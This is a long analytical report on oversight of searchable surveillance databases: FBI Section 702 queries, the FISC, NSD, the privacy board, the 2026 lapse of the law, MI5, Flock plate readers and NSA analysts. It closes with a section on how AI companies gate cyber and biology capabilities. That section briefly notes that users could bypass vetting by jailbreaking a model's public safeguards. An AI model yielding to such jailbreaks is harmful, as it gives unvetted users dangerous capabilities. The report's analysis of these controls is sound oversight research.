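A change in the rules can change the compliance rate even when staff behave as before. In its reviews of the 18 field offices and the headquarters division, NSD found 149 violations among 10,667 searches labelled as foreign. One user committed 43 of them by searching for spam to mark it as reviewed and uninteresting. These searches were violations because they were not attempts to find foreign intelligence. In September 2024 the FISC approved new rules that exempt such searches. Without those 43 violations, the compliance rate in these reviews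 would rise from 98.6 to 99.0 percent.

The participants filter could have affected the rate much more, in the other direction. Once NSD decided that each use was a query, an unknown number of past clicks became violations. Nobody could count them, so they didn't lower the FBI's compliance rate. The rate covers only events that the software records as queries, so NSD could have audited every log entry without discovering that the filter existed.

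## Did oversight survive institutional and political pressure?

The FBI's logs can miss searches, so its access controls depend on overseers who look beyond the logs and can make the bureau change. In 2025 the FBI moved to abolish the senior post heading its audit office, and President Trump removed Democratic members of the main privacy watchdog. In June 2026 Congress let Section 702 lapse, partly because of a dispute over one appointment.

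An overseer is of little use unless it knows what staff are doing and is free to object. The power to stop them also helps. The main overseers of the FBI's searches differ widely in these respects.

| Overseer | Answers to | Main source of information | Strongest power |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISC | No one in the executive branch | Government reports and notices | Refusing or limiting the yearly approval |
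| NSD | Attorney general | FBI logs and visits to field offices | Reporting violations to the court and Congress |
| FBI Office of Internal Auditing | FBI leadership | FBI logs | Proposing new FBI policies |
| Justice Department inspector general | Attorney general and Congress | Documents, interviews and NSD's findings | Publishing findings |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | President | Agency documents and briefings | Publishing findings |
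| Congress | Voters | Reports from the agencies and the other overseers | Changing the law or letting it expire |

Only the court and Congress can shut the programme down, and they are the furthest from the FBI's daily work.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General concluded in October 2025 that the bad searches came to light, and the FBI reformed, because of oversight. Critics stress how much this oversight depends on the agencies' honesty. ExposeFacts' *Institutional Lack of Candor* says that the FISC "has no independent means to verify compliance" and that judges have complained repeatedly about late notice of violations.

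Oversight worked, but slowly. NSD's lawyers noticed the rise in improper searches, the FISC ruled against the FBI, and Justice Department leaders ordered the new software default that ended most accidental searches. The FBI might have changed little on its own, since it was still defending some of the searches in 2021. But NSD saw the problem growing in about 2016, and it took five years to get a fix that requires one click from each user.

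### What the judges hear, and when

The court's worst surprise of this period came from the NSA. The NSA gets messages from email companies, but it also intercepts some messages as they cross the main lines of the internet, which is called upstream collection. In 2011, upstream collection accounted for only about 9 percent of the internet messages the NSA collected under Section 702. But it could pick up several messages bundled together, including some that had nothing to do with a target, so the rules banned analysts from searching upstream data for information about Americans.

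On 26 September 2016 the government sent the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court its procedures for the coming year, and the court had 30 days to rule on them. The judge held a hearing on 4 October, partly about compliance. On 24 October, two days before her deadline, the government told her that NSA analysts had been running the banned searches more often than it had disclosed, according to the court's April 2017 opinion. The NSA's inspector general and compliance office had found the problem. The problem was "widespread at all periods of review", Lawfare reports, but the court redacted the number of analysts and searches involved.

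At a second hearing, on 26 October, Judge Rosemary Collyer accused the government of an institutional "lack of candor". The intelligence agencies' account, *Release of the FISC Opinion Approving the 2016 Section 702 Certifications*, calls the searches "inadvertent". That may be fair to the analysts, but it doesn't explain why the court heard about the searches so late. The delay was ten months, according to emptywheel's *NSA’s Unsatisfying Response to Rosemary Collyer’s “Lack of Candor” Accusations*, and an NSA lawyer later had to explain it at a Senate hearing.

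Collyer refused to approve the procedures on time. She extended the deadline to the end of January 2017, but was not satisfied with what the government told her early that month. When the government asked for another extension, until 26 May, she gave it until 28 April. On 30 March the government proposed substantial changes to the NSA's collection, and on 26 April she approved the programme with extra reporting requirements. That year the NSA gave up "abouts" collection, in which it gathered messages that merely mentioned a target. Congress has since banned the practice, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reports that it has not resumed.

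This is probably the best result the court has got from its yearly review. But the wait had little effect on the NSA, because the previous year's approvals stayed in force by law and collection continued for six months while the judge could not say whether the rules were adequate. She also had to find that each delay was consistent with national security, and for the first extension she relied on what the government told her. The blog emptywheel complained that her opinion imposed no consequences and that she had not appointed an outside lawyer to argue the other side.

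RISAA has since dealt with the second complaint. It requires outside lawyers to take part in every yearly review and gives members of Congress limited access to the court's proceedings. Outside lawyers can be very useful. For example, they proposed the written reasons that the FBI adopted after the 2018 ruling. But they too get their facts from the government, so they can mostly challenge only its arguments.

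### Approval after approval

The 2018 ruling is the clearest case of the court telling the FBI no. The government appealed and lost, and the FBI began changing its search software in 2019.

The court did not go as far again. It criticised the FBI's searches in 2020 and 2022 but approved the programme both times. In March 2026 it objected to the agencies' filter tools but renewed the programme for another year.

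One reason is how much the government says it would lose. In 2025, 63 percent of the articles in the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary prepared for the president, contained Section 702 information from the NSA, up from 59 percent the year before. Officials have presented this as evidence that most of the brief "relies on" the programme, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), which cites NPR's reporting. An article can contain information without needing it, so the real dependence is probably lower. But a judge has no good way to work out how much lower, and would take a serious risk by cutting off the information to find out.

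That argument is much weaker for the FBI's searches than for the programme as a whole. The FBI receives messages from only about 3 percent of targets, and the court could restrict the bureau's access while leaving the NSA's collection alone. Judge Walton similarly barred NSA analysts from the phone records in 2009. Judge Contreras threatened to cut the number of FBI staff with access in 2022, but the FBI had already made most of its improvement by then, so the threat can't explain much of it. If the court had made that threat in 2018 and carried it out in 2020, the FBI might have changed its software sooner.

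### The auditors lose their chief

Most of what the court knows about the FBI comes from the Justice Department's National Security Division (NSD). The department both investigates violations and prepares the government's case for renewing the programme each time despite them. NSD has still reported many embarrassing facts, but in 2021 it agreed to leave its disagreements with the FBI out of future notices to the court.

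The FBI's own auditors were supposed to catch problems earlier. In 2020 Attorney General William Barr ordered the bureau to create an Office of Internal Auditing, led by an assistant director. The office has consistently had more than a dozen vacancies. It did build tools that let the heads of field offices see their staff's searches almost in real time, and it proposed changes to FBI policy. But NSD officials told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that the auditors did not know the subject well enough to take over reporting violations to the court.

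In March 2025 employees learned that the office would become part of the bureau's Inspection Division and lose its assistant director's post. The assistant director resigned in April, and an acting section chief took over. As of October, the Justice Department had not yet approved the reorganisation.

The merger could make it easier for auditors to pass on suspicious searches, because the Inspection Division already investigates suspected deliberate misuse. But someone sometimes has to tell the head of a large field office that the office is breaking the rules, and this is presumably harder for a section chief than for an assistant director. The FBI made the change less than a year after RISAA gave its auditors more to do.

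This leaves more of the work to NSD, whose position has become less secure. As enacted, RISAA required audits of every labelled U.S. person query only until April 2026. On 2 April, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board described the audits as current practice, and the inspector general had urged NSD to keep checking every query. The Justice Department does not seem to have said publicly whether NSD has done so. If NSD has gone back to sampling, some small offices could again wait years for a visit. Even if it hasn't, full audits may now be a policy that an attorney general can drop without asking Congress.

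### The rise in sensitive searches

Full audits are especially valuable for sensitive searches, whose official count rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. NSD counted 1,075 in the single year after RISAA, more than both official figures combined, so the two counts must measure different things. The actual increase could be much larger or much smaller than the official figures suggest.

The increase also does not show that the FBI was spying on the president's opponents. The FBI may search for a senator's name to find out whether foreign hackers have read the senator's email. NSD had found no sensitive query that failed the query standard in the year after RISAA.

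But that year ended in April 2025, so the audit missed most of the period of the increase. Outsiders cannot tell whether the later searches were as well founded. RISAA provides some protection by keeping political appointees out of the approval process for certain sensitive searches. It also requires the FBI to tell congressional leaders and the member concerned about a search on a member of Congress. A senator who is notified can object, but a journalist or pastor has no equivalent right to notice and will probably never know about the search.

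### A watchdog with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is an obvious place to send questions like these. Congress designed it as a five-member, bipartisan panel, whose members the president nominates and the Senate confirms for six-year terms. It can examine secret programmes and tell the public what it finds, but it cannot give agencies orders.

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump returned to office, a White House official emailed Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, and told them to resign within two days or lose their jobs. They refused, and the White House dismissed them. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, also a Democrat, was already planning to leave. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight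 body* (2025) counts her among those fired but notes that she did not join the lawsuit that followed. Beth Williams, a Republican, was the only member left. The board needs three members for a quorum, and without a quorum it could not open or close projects.

LeBlanc and Felten sued in February. They argued that they were fired only to deprive the board of its quorum and so keep Congress and the public from learning how the administration treated privacy. The case went to Judge Walton, who had dealt with the NSA's phone records sixteen years earlier. In May he ruled that Congress had meant the board to be independent, even though the law did not explicitly protect its members from removal, and he ordered the government to reinstate both men.

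They kept their jobs only until 1 July, when the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington, suspended Walton's order. The judges thought the government would probably win, because the president can normally fire officials of this rank unless a statute clearly says otherwise. In October the court put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, a similar dispute about the Federal Trade Commission, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025). The privacy board case was still open in January 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*.

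A win would now help the board less than it would have in 2025. Felten's term had formally expired, and he could have stayed only until 29 January 2026. LeBlanc's term runs until 2028, but he and Williams would still be one member short of a quorum.

Lucky timing allowed the board to publish a report on Section 702 in April 2026. Its members had approved the project in December 2024, a month before the firings, and a policy they adopted in October 2024 let staff finish approved work without a quorum. No board with a quorum voted on the report. The staff concluded that the programme was among the country's most valuable intelligence tools, that its privacy protections were robust, and that the 2024 reforms seemed to be working.

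The report deserves to be taken seriously. Its main compliance figure, 98.5 percent, almost matches the inspector general's. It disclosed the jump in sensitive searches and warned that fear of punishment might be stopping staff from running useful ones. But nobody was left on the board to write a dissent, and the compliance figure rests on the same government audits as the inspector general's. The public version also refers to the FBI's "previous use" of a filter function, although the FISC had objected to filter tools at several agencies two weeks earlier. The board's staff gave Congress a longer classified version, which may contain more information.

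### Why Congress let the law lapse

Congress had set Section 702 to expire in April 2026 to force itself to review the programme. Members who wanted a warrant requirement saw the deadline as their best chance to get one.

Lawmakers who wanted a warrant requirement prevented a long renewal but did not get the requirement. Congress first moved the deadline from 20 to 30 April. On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal with new oversight rules and criminal penalties for abuse, but no warrant requirement. The Senate declined to take it up. The next day both chambers agreed to another short extension, which the House passed 261 to 111, according to The Washington Times (2026). Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican who wanted changes, told the newspaper that every day without a long-term extension kept reform possible.

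At the start of June a deal seemed close. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, had proposed another three-year renewal, and there was hope that Mark Warner, the committee's senior Democrat, would support it. Then, on 2 June, Trump chose Bill Pulte as acting Director of National Intelligence.

Pulte ran the agency that regulates the big government-backed mortgage companies and had no background in intelligence. He had also sent the Justice Department allegations of mortgage fraud against several people whom Trump regarded as enemies. Warner accused him of having "weaponized" confidential information in that job. Democrats who had been ready to renew the law said they would rather let it lapse.

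Early on 5 June the Senate voted 47–52 against taking up the renewal, according to Roll Call's *FISA reauthorization stalls in early-morning Senate vote* (2026). Seven Republicans and one Democrat voted against their parties. Opponents objected to the lack of privacy changes, to Pulte, or to both. On 11 June the House rejected a short extension 198–218. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and one of the programme's firmest supporters, pointed out that Pulte could in theory run searches on Americans. He called this "a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old", as quoted in Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026).

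Supporters of Section 702 had argued for years that internal rules, audits and the FISC made it safe, but Himes's worry suggests that its safety also depended on who the director was. He had a specific reason for concern, because the National Counterterrorism Center, which holds raw Section 702 messages, belongs to the director's office, and Congress wrote its strictest search rules only for the FBI. More broadly, internal controls protect people only as long as senior officials want them to, and many of the law's own defenders did not trust that Pulte would.

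Hours after the House vote, Trump said he would nominate Jay Clayton, a federal prosecutor, as permanent director, which might have saved the renewal. But on 17 June, the day of the confirmation hearing and five days after the law lapsed, Trump told Clayton not to attend because he wanted Clayton's successor as prosecutor in place first. "I've never been asked to slow a nomination down before," said the Republican Senate leader, John Thune, according to Roll Call's *Wrapup* (2026). Trump also asked Congress to add a voter ID bill to the surveillance law, though the bill had no chance in the Senate.

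### Surveillance without a statute

The repeal took effect automatically on 12 June, but very little changed because the law's transition rules keep existing orders in effect until they expire, and the FISC had approved a year of surveillance in March. The court also kept its authority to oversee that surveillance.

Some members of Congress had doubted that this would work. Himes said that continuing under the court's approval had never been tested in court. Rick Crawford, the Republican who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, feared that communications companies would stop cooperating once they lost their protection from customers' lawsuits. The Congressional Research Service found better grounds for confidence. The transition rules keep the companies' protection in place, and the FISC can order a reluctant company to comply and hold it in contempt if it refuses. The court had also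 faced a similar question in 2008, after Section 702's predecessor expired, and decided that the government could still enforce directives issued under the old law.

The main difficulty comes when the approvals run out on 17 March 2027, because the government would then generally need an individual probable-cause order for each target. In 2025 it had nearly 600 times as many targets under Section 702 as under the probable-cause rules. It would have to stop most of the surveillance or find another legal basis for it.

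Two Republican committee chairmen, Cotton and Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, had started looking for a substitute before the law expired. On 6 June they wrote to Secretary of State Marco Rubio, asking him to have the intelligence agencies list the targets they might lose, find other ways to monitor them and, if necessary, draft an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap.

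The letter asked only for a draft executive order, but that is still a surprising request from the heads of two committees that oversee this surveillance. An executive order would not automatically include the FISC's yearly review or the limits that Congress had put on FBI searches, and a president could rewrite it without a vote. Letting the law expire is the strongest power Congress has over the programme, but using it could move some of the surveillance to where Congress and the court have less control.

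### The last weeks of the old Congress

The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, and supporters of Section 702 in both parties began trying to renew it before then. Pulte had led the director's office only briefly, and Sledge reports that the collapse in Democratic support for the law was temporary.

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, described a plan to attach the renewal to the yearly defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, openly explained the hurry by saying that a renewal in early 2027 would produce "a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). The Director of National Intelligence, the attorney general and the head of the CIA wrote to Congress that month, warning that delay would endanger people in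 the United States and troops abroad.

More than 25 civil society groups asked Congress on 12 November to keep the renewal out of the defence bill. They wanted a proper debate and a vote on requiring a court order for searches on Americans. Their case is stronger because the FISC's March 2026 ruling is still secret, so Congress would renew the programme before the public could read the court's latest objections. Senator Wyden, who opposed a renewal without major reforms, said he had never felt so close to achieving them.

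On 18 November, House and Senate negotiators were still working on the defence bill and had not settled whether to include Section 702. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, published on 4 December, still treats the question as open. If the attempt to include it fails, the new Congress will have about ten weeks to agree on a law before the court's approval expires.

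## Do other searchable databases show the same pattern?

Some of the FBI's problems were specific to the bureau, such as its outdated database and its long disagreement with its auditors over the query standard. Three other cases, each with a different gate, help to separate those problems from the ones that access controls have in general. Britain's domestic security service, MI5, needs both a minister and a judge to approve its warrants. American police officers can search a national network of number-plate cameras on their own authority, as long as they type a reason. NSA analysts may use the agency's surveillance only for foreign intelligence, but a few used it to spy on their partners.

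### MI5's two approvals

Since 2018, before MI5 can intercept someone's communications, the Home Secretary must decide that the warrant is necessary and proportionate, and then a judicial commissioner, a senior judge, must approve that decision. Before 2018, the Home Secretary decided alone. Under both systems, the Home Secretary has also had to make sure that MI5 would limit copying of the material and destroy it once nobody needed it.

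This gate looks much stronger than the FBI's, although it controls what MI5 collects and not each later search. MI5 broke the rules on handling material after collection. It kept much of its material in a computer system that official documents call only the "technology environment", and one internal paper compared much of that system to the "wild west". Analysts could copy files into shared folders there, and some of the data stores had no process for deleting anything. MI5 couldn't show that it had deleted confidential lawyer-client exchanges when it should have.

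MI5 had early signs of the problem, according to *Liberty and Privacy International v Security Service* (2023), a judgment of the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about British surveillance. An MI5 minute of 18 November 2014 recorded that the service was keeping a vast amount of data it didn't need. Eight days later, the commissioner who then oversaw interception inspected MI5 and concluded that its compliance was good. The tribunal accepted that MI5 had answered his office's enquiries properly. In January 2016 an MI5 compliance team warned that data might be in "ungoverned spaces". MI5 did not brief the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the judicial commissioners, until 27 February 2019.

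By then MI5's leaders had known for some time. A board paper in October 2018 warned that MI5 could not give its overseers "robust assurances", and that the commissioner might refuse further warrants until it fixed the problem. The same month, MI5 told the Home Office that it no longer needed to brief the commissioner, because it had downgraded the risk from red to amber. In December its information policy director advised the board to report the matter as soon as possible. A board committee agreed to do so on 24 January 2019. A week later, MI5's deputy head wrote to the commissioner that the work of adapting to the new surveillance law had "gone well so far".

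The commissioner, an appeal court judge, Sir Adrian Fulford, moved much faster. He asked for a written account, sent in inspectors and issued a decision on 5 April, less than six weeks after the briefing. Fulford (2019), in *Applications for approval of warrants by the Home Office*, wrote that MI5 had held data in an "undoubted unlawful manner" and that judges had approved warrants without knowing the facts. He placed MI5's use of the system under "special measures". Inspectors would visit often and talk directly to staff, and the commissioners would probably refuse warrants if MI5 could not reassure them.

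Fulford still let MI5 collect data, because he was satisfied that it could handle new material lawfully. In the short term, the main protection was that staff now knew the rules. He acknowledged that this meant trusting staff to obey the law and having inspectors check afterwards, as in many other areas his office oversaw. So although a minister and a judge had to approve MI5's warrants, the data it collected depended on much the same protection as the FBI's.

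### What ministers were told

The Home Office had heard about the problem more than two years before Fulford did. In December 2016 the Home Secretary received a quarterly report that MI5 had a "red risk" of not complying with the law on handling information. In March 2017 another report described the risk as "very high" and long-standing.

Nobody at the Home Office found out which legal duties MI5 might be breaching, or on which computer system. Officials had meant to give ministers specific advice that March, but the terrorist attack on Westminster Bridge disrupted this plan. The official who oversaw MI5 told the tribunal he had understood the entry as a warning about future breaches, not a report of current ones. MI5 did little to correct him. In 2018 it assured the Home Office in writing that it would be ready to operate "in full compliance" with the new law.

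The tribunal thought the language of risk had helped to hide the breaches. It quoted a Canadian judge who had criticised his country's intelligence service for labelling illegal activities as "high legal risk". Managers can accept a risk if they think an operation's benefits justify it, but they have no right to accept breaking the law. MI5's board had discussed whether there were "options for accepting more risk in this area", which the tribunal called extraordinary.

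The judges ruled that MI5 had held data unlawfully from late 2014 to April 2019, and that the Home Secretary had acted irrationally by not asking about the scale of the problem. A ministerial statement carried by Parallel Parliament (2023) says the Home Secretaries' own unlawful conduct began in December 2016, when the first warning arrived.

The ruling changed little for MI5. The tribunal refused to cancel the warrants or order MI5 to destroy the data, saying this would be very damaging to national security. It also found that MI5 had kept only a small proportion of the material for too long, and saw no evidence of harm to any individual. The practical remedy had come earlier, from Fulford's office. MI5 introduced automatic deletion, rules for labelling folders containing lawyers' material, and logs inspectors could check. After six months of inspections, the commissioner judged the system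 "fit for purpose", according to IPCO's *Compliance inspections of MI5 complete* (2019). MI5 took longer to delete the old data.

Liberty and Privacy International, the campaign groups that brought the case, argued that oversight had failed because it relied on MI5 to report itself. The tribunal replied that Fulford's vigorous response showed the system worked. His response does show that a commissioner who can refuse warrants has real power over MI5 once he knows about a problem. But he needed MI5 to tell him, and he learned of this one more than four years after the November 2014 minute. The American judges who supervised the NSA's phone records had also relied on the agency to tell them about problems.

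### Typing a reason

The company Flock Safety has installed more than 120,000 roadside cameras that read the number plates of passing cars. Police can search the records without a warrant to see where a car has been. An officer logs in with an account issued by their department and enters a plate and a reason. The software logs the search, and department leaders can audit the log. About three-quarters of Flock's police customers share their data nationally, according to the ACLU of Oregon, so their logs also show searches by officers in other states.

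Logs that reporters and campaigners obtained in 2025 and 2026 show that the reasons officers entered for their searches were often uninformative. In Norfolk, Virginia, "cj", "stolen" and "inv" were the reasons given for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years, according to *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026). The Institute for Justice, which compiled the database, is a law firm that is suing the city over its cameras. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" without anyone noticing.

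In June 2025 Flock added a filter to the reason box to block searches for purposes that a state prohibits, such as investigating abortions with data from Illinois. The ACLU (2026), a national civil liberties group, reports that officers soon found they could get past the filter by typing "investigation", or even "hehehe". *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety*, a letter to customers from the Flock executive Colwell, says the company made officers pick an offence type from a menu in December 2025. The FBI had abandoned its own menu of reasons four years earlier. The ACLU objects that a menu simply gives officers a list of acceptable answers.

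Logs from Danville, Illinois, obtained by the technology news site 404 Media, show that many officers around the country openly gave "immigration" and "ICE" as reasons for their searches. ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency, had no contract with Flock and got data by asking local police. In Texas, the Alvin school district's own officers apparently could not search its cameras for immigration purposes, but police from other states routinely did, according to The 74's *Local Police Aid ICE by Tapping School Cameras Amid Trump’s Immigration Crackdown*.

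School police in Buford, Georgia, used Flock to check whether pupils lived in the district. EFF found that they recorded this as the reason for more than 375 searches between January 2025 and March 2026, over half of their total. Flock's contracts limit police to "bona fide investigations" of crime. The schools say the searches combat "residency fraud", so they may believe they are within the limit, but most people would not expect police to use a crime-fighting tool mainly to check where pupils live.

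These officers did not need to disguise their reasons, because nothing happened when they stated them. A truthful log entry protects people only if the software blocks the search or someone reads the entry and objects.

Flock responded to the immigration searches by restricting federal users. In Flock Safety's *Ensuring Local Compliance* (2025), the company said it would no longer add them to its statewide and nationwide search tools and would label them clearly as federal. The restrictions didn't cover local officers searching on ICE's behalf. A later log from Ball State University in Indiana, also reported by 404 Media, lists 38 immigration searches by Florida's wildlife police. The reasons entered included "Immigration (civil/administrative) - I.C.E.", which looks like a menu option. It isn't clear whether the university objected to such searches. In August 2026 Flock announced that camera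 owners would be able to choose which offences outside agencies could search for.

### Officers who searched for their exes

The worst abuses were personal. The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026) reports that authorities had accused at least 50 officers of misusing number-plate readers or charged them with doing so. In 26 of the cases, investigators said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, exes, exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet. A Wisconsin officer, who has pleaded not guilty, allegedly labelled searches for his girlfriend's car as "welfare" checks.

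Anyone who looked could easily have spotted these searches. A police chief in Georgia searched for his ex-girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m. The Institute for Justice lists a Louisiana deputy who searched for his former fiancée's plate thousands of times over several years. His department fired him after a reporter asked about the searches.

The chief's ex-girlfriend learned from Have I Been Flocked, a campaign website that compiles released logs, how often he had searched for her. Complaining to the police department was not a realistic option for her, because he ran it.

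In April 2026, Flock launched Audit Assistance, a tool that looks for suspicious patterns, such as repeated searches for one plate or bursts of searches at night. About a third of police customers had switched it on by August, and many soon found offenders. Savannah fired six police employees that month. Another Georgia officer was facing charges over searches from 2024 and 2025 (Croft, 2026, *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool*).

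The Institute for Justice's database lists 197 incidents, including some wrongful stops and other errors as well as misuse. More than 80 of them date from July to September 2026. Departments had begun to check their logs, and reporters were asking for them. That probably explains the cluster, since it is very unlikely that so many officers started misbehaving that summer.

About a week after the Post's investigation, Flock's chief executive announced that the optional safeguards would become mandatory. By the end of the year, every police customer would have to use Audit Assistance and every search would need a case code (Langley, 2026, *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*). Officers could skip the code in an emergency, but the software would flag the search for review. It would also suspend users whose searches looked abnormal, pending an administrator's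 review.

Flock had offered the case-code rule as an option since July 2025. Garrett Langley told The Washington Post that he had expected state and local politicians to insist on it. "And they haven't," he said (*Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network*, 2026). Flock's customers are the police departments whose officers the rule would inconvenience, which may also explain some of the delay.

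A case code is easier to verify than "inv", but someone still has to do it. In some towns the administrator who reviews flagged searches is the police chief, and several chiefs are among the accused. Outsiders can also check less than they used to. Since December 2025, when departments receive logs of other agencies' searches, the logs have omitted officers' names and the plates they searched for, according to a police reply quoted in Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*. The reply said the change protects officers and active investigations, but the change also removes the details that a stalking victim would need.

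States have begun to write their own rules. An executive order in Missouri requires officers to state a "legitimate purpose" and departments to audit searches every month and delete records unconnected to an active investigation within 30 days. But the law often provides no criminal penalty for misuse. In San Jose, California, an officer looked up a woman who had accused his cousin of domestic violence and told the cousin where she had been. The police fired the officer, but prosecutors did not charge him, at least partly because the state's law on unauthorised searches does not cover number-plate data, according to *The Flock Backlash Catches Up to the Tech* (Lartey, 2026).

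### Personal misuse at the NSA

The NSA disclosed similar cases in 2013, after press reports about them led Senator Charles Grassley to ask its inspector general for details. The NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) replied that investigators had confirmed 12 cases of intentional misuse since January 2003. Two more investigations were open, and the office was considering whether to start another.

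Most of the people who misused NSA systems had looked up the phone numbers or email addresses of current or former lovers, or of people they had met socially. Most of the targets were foreigners, but some were American, according to Help Net Security's *NSA letter reveals details of NSA analysts spying on their lovers*. The blog emptywheel (2013) noted that about half of the offenders came from other agencies and had access to NSA systems.

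The Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organisation, counted two cases in the letter that an audit or other internal check had clearly uncovered and five that came to light because the employee confessed. The letter did not explain how the NSA discovered the other five. Even if audits found all of those, confessions revealed five of the 12 known cases. If the NSA's audits had been catching nearly everyone, few people would have been left to confess.

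The consequences were mild. In nearly every case the worker retired before the agency could punish them, according to AP's *NSA watchdog details surveillance misuse* (2013). The Justice Department prosecuted nobody, although the military punished two people under its own law. Half the cases dated from 2003 to 2006, so the public learned of them at least seven years later.

Misuse continued after the disclosure. The Brennan Center lists later searches of Section 702 data by NSA analysts checking on a prospective tenant and two people from a dating site. It is hard to tell from these cases whether personal misuse became more or less common.

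### What recurs, and what the cases cannot show

Evidence of a failure often existed for years before anyone with the power to stop it noticed. MI5 had minutes and board papers, police departments had logs showing the same officer searching for the same plate hundreds of times, and the Justice Department's auditors had watched the FBI's improper searches rise for years. Each organisation had a fairly simple fix, such as automatic deletion or a compulsory case code, but adopted it widely only under outside pressure.

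Written reasons for searches also got worse in both systems whose records allow a comparison. The FBI now has a lawyer read them before each search on an American, while under Flock's new rules most of the reading happens after the search, and software does much of it.

The FBI's biggest problem, huge batches of searches run by people who misunderstood the rules, does not appear in the other cases. Deliberate misuse, which seems to have been rare at the FBI, dominates the number-plate and NSA cases. But those cases were found in ways that favor deliberate misuse, so they don't show that police officers and NSA analysts are less honest than FBI agents. Grassley asked the NSA only about intentional misuse, and the Post looked for officers accused of it. Stalking also tends to be discovered because the victim notices something wrong, whereas the target of a careless search usually never learns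 of it.

Reporters, campaigners and victims uncovered much of the number-plate misuse because they could get some of the logs under public-records laws. Nobody outside MI5 or the NSA could have obtained those agencies' logs this way.

All of these cases are known because something went wrong. A database that staff have used properly for twenty years produces no tribunal judgment or newspaper investigation, but neither does one whose abuses nobody has discovered, so outsiders cannot tell the two apart. The cases therefore show that violations can continue for years even when a minister, a judge and a complete log are all in place, but not how often this happens.

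The same problem affects the numbers within each case. The ACLU points out that nobody knows whether Flock's audits catch 95 percent of offenders or 5 percent. If departments had caught 95 percent, the Post's 50 officers would imply about 53 offenders in total. At 5 percent, there would be 1,000. That would still be less than 1 percent of Flock's roughly 140,000 active users, but 1,000 offenders would probably have followed far more people than 53 would.

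The FBI's record is better evidence on this point because its auditors also examined searches that nobody had complained about. They counted both proper and improper searches, so they could estimate what share failed the standard before and after the reforms. An independent auditor could produce a comparable figure for number-plate searches by checking a random sample of logged searches against the police department's case files.

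## How is access to dangerous AI capabilities gated today?

OpenAI and Anthropic sell their strongest models to the public but restrict what those models will do in cybersecurity and biology. Professionals whose work runs into the restrictions can apply to have them relaxed. For security work, OpenAI's scheme is called Trusted Access for Cyber or, more recently, Daybreak, and Anthropic's is the Cyber Verification Program. Both companies ask about purpose mainly in the application. Once approved, a customer can send thousands of requests without giving a reason for any of them, whereas an FBI analyst has to write a reason for every search on an American.

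### One model, two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Only vetted customers can use Mythos, while anyone can buy Fable, which has extra safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas. On a test of scientific research, Mythos scored 75.3 percent and Fable 74.6 percent, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The safeguards seem to hinder most researchers very little, though they could still seriously hinder a biologist whose whole project falls in the blocked area.

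OpenAI does something similar with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own risk framework. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The public gets Astra with standard safeguards. Approved customers can get access with fewer refusals, and some can also use separate models built for security work.

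Anyone who pays for Fable or Astra is already using the restricted model, whereas an outsider can't search the FBI's database because he has no account. Only the safeguards keep a paying user from the model's dangerous abilities. If he can trick the model into ignoring them, he doesn't need to apply for access, so vetting does little unless the public safeguards are strong. OpenAI reports that Astra resists these tricks, called jailbreaks, much better than its predecessor did.

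### From invitations to applications

In April 2026 Anthropic first limited access to an early model, Mythos Preview, to 11 large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the aim as using the model for defence before similar abilities spread. In June the company extended the project to about 150 more organisations. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that Anthropic had to switch off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all users that month after a White House directive.

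In October Anthropic opened applications to security professionals generally and divided access into three tiers, described in its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware, responding to break-ins and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses, and an organisation can give it to at most 75 people. Specialized Access, for up to 25 people, covers tests of critical systems such as power grids and transfers between banks. Members of Project Glasswing moved into this top tier.

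OpenAI has two tiers. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work, like Anthropic's first tier, and Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks and advanced research into security flaws. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that when OpenAI tested requests for advanced security work in August, its standard model answered 1.5 percent of them, the version for Blue customers answered 2 percent, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model for Red customers, answered 95 percent. Approval for Blue therefore made almost no difference to the riskiest requests, and the most important decision is who gets Red. The figures come from OpenAI's own test and cover a model it has since surpassed.

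The table sets the two programmes against the six parts of a gate.

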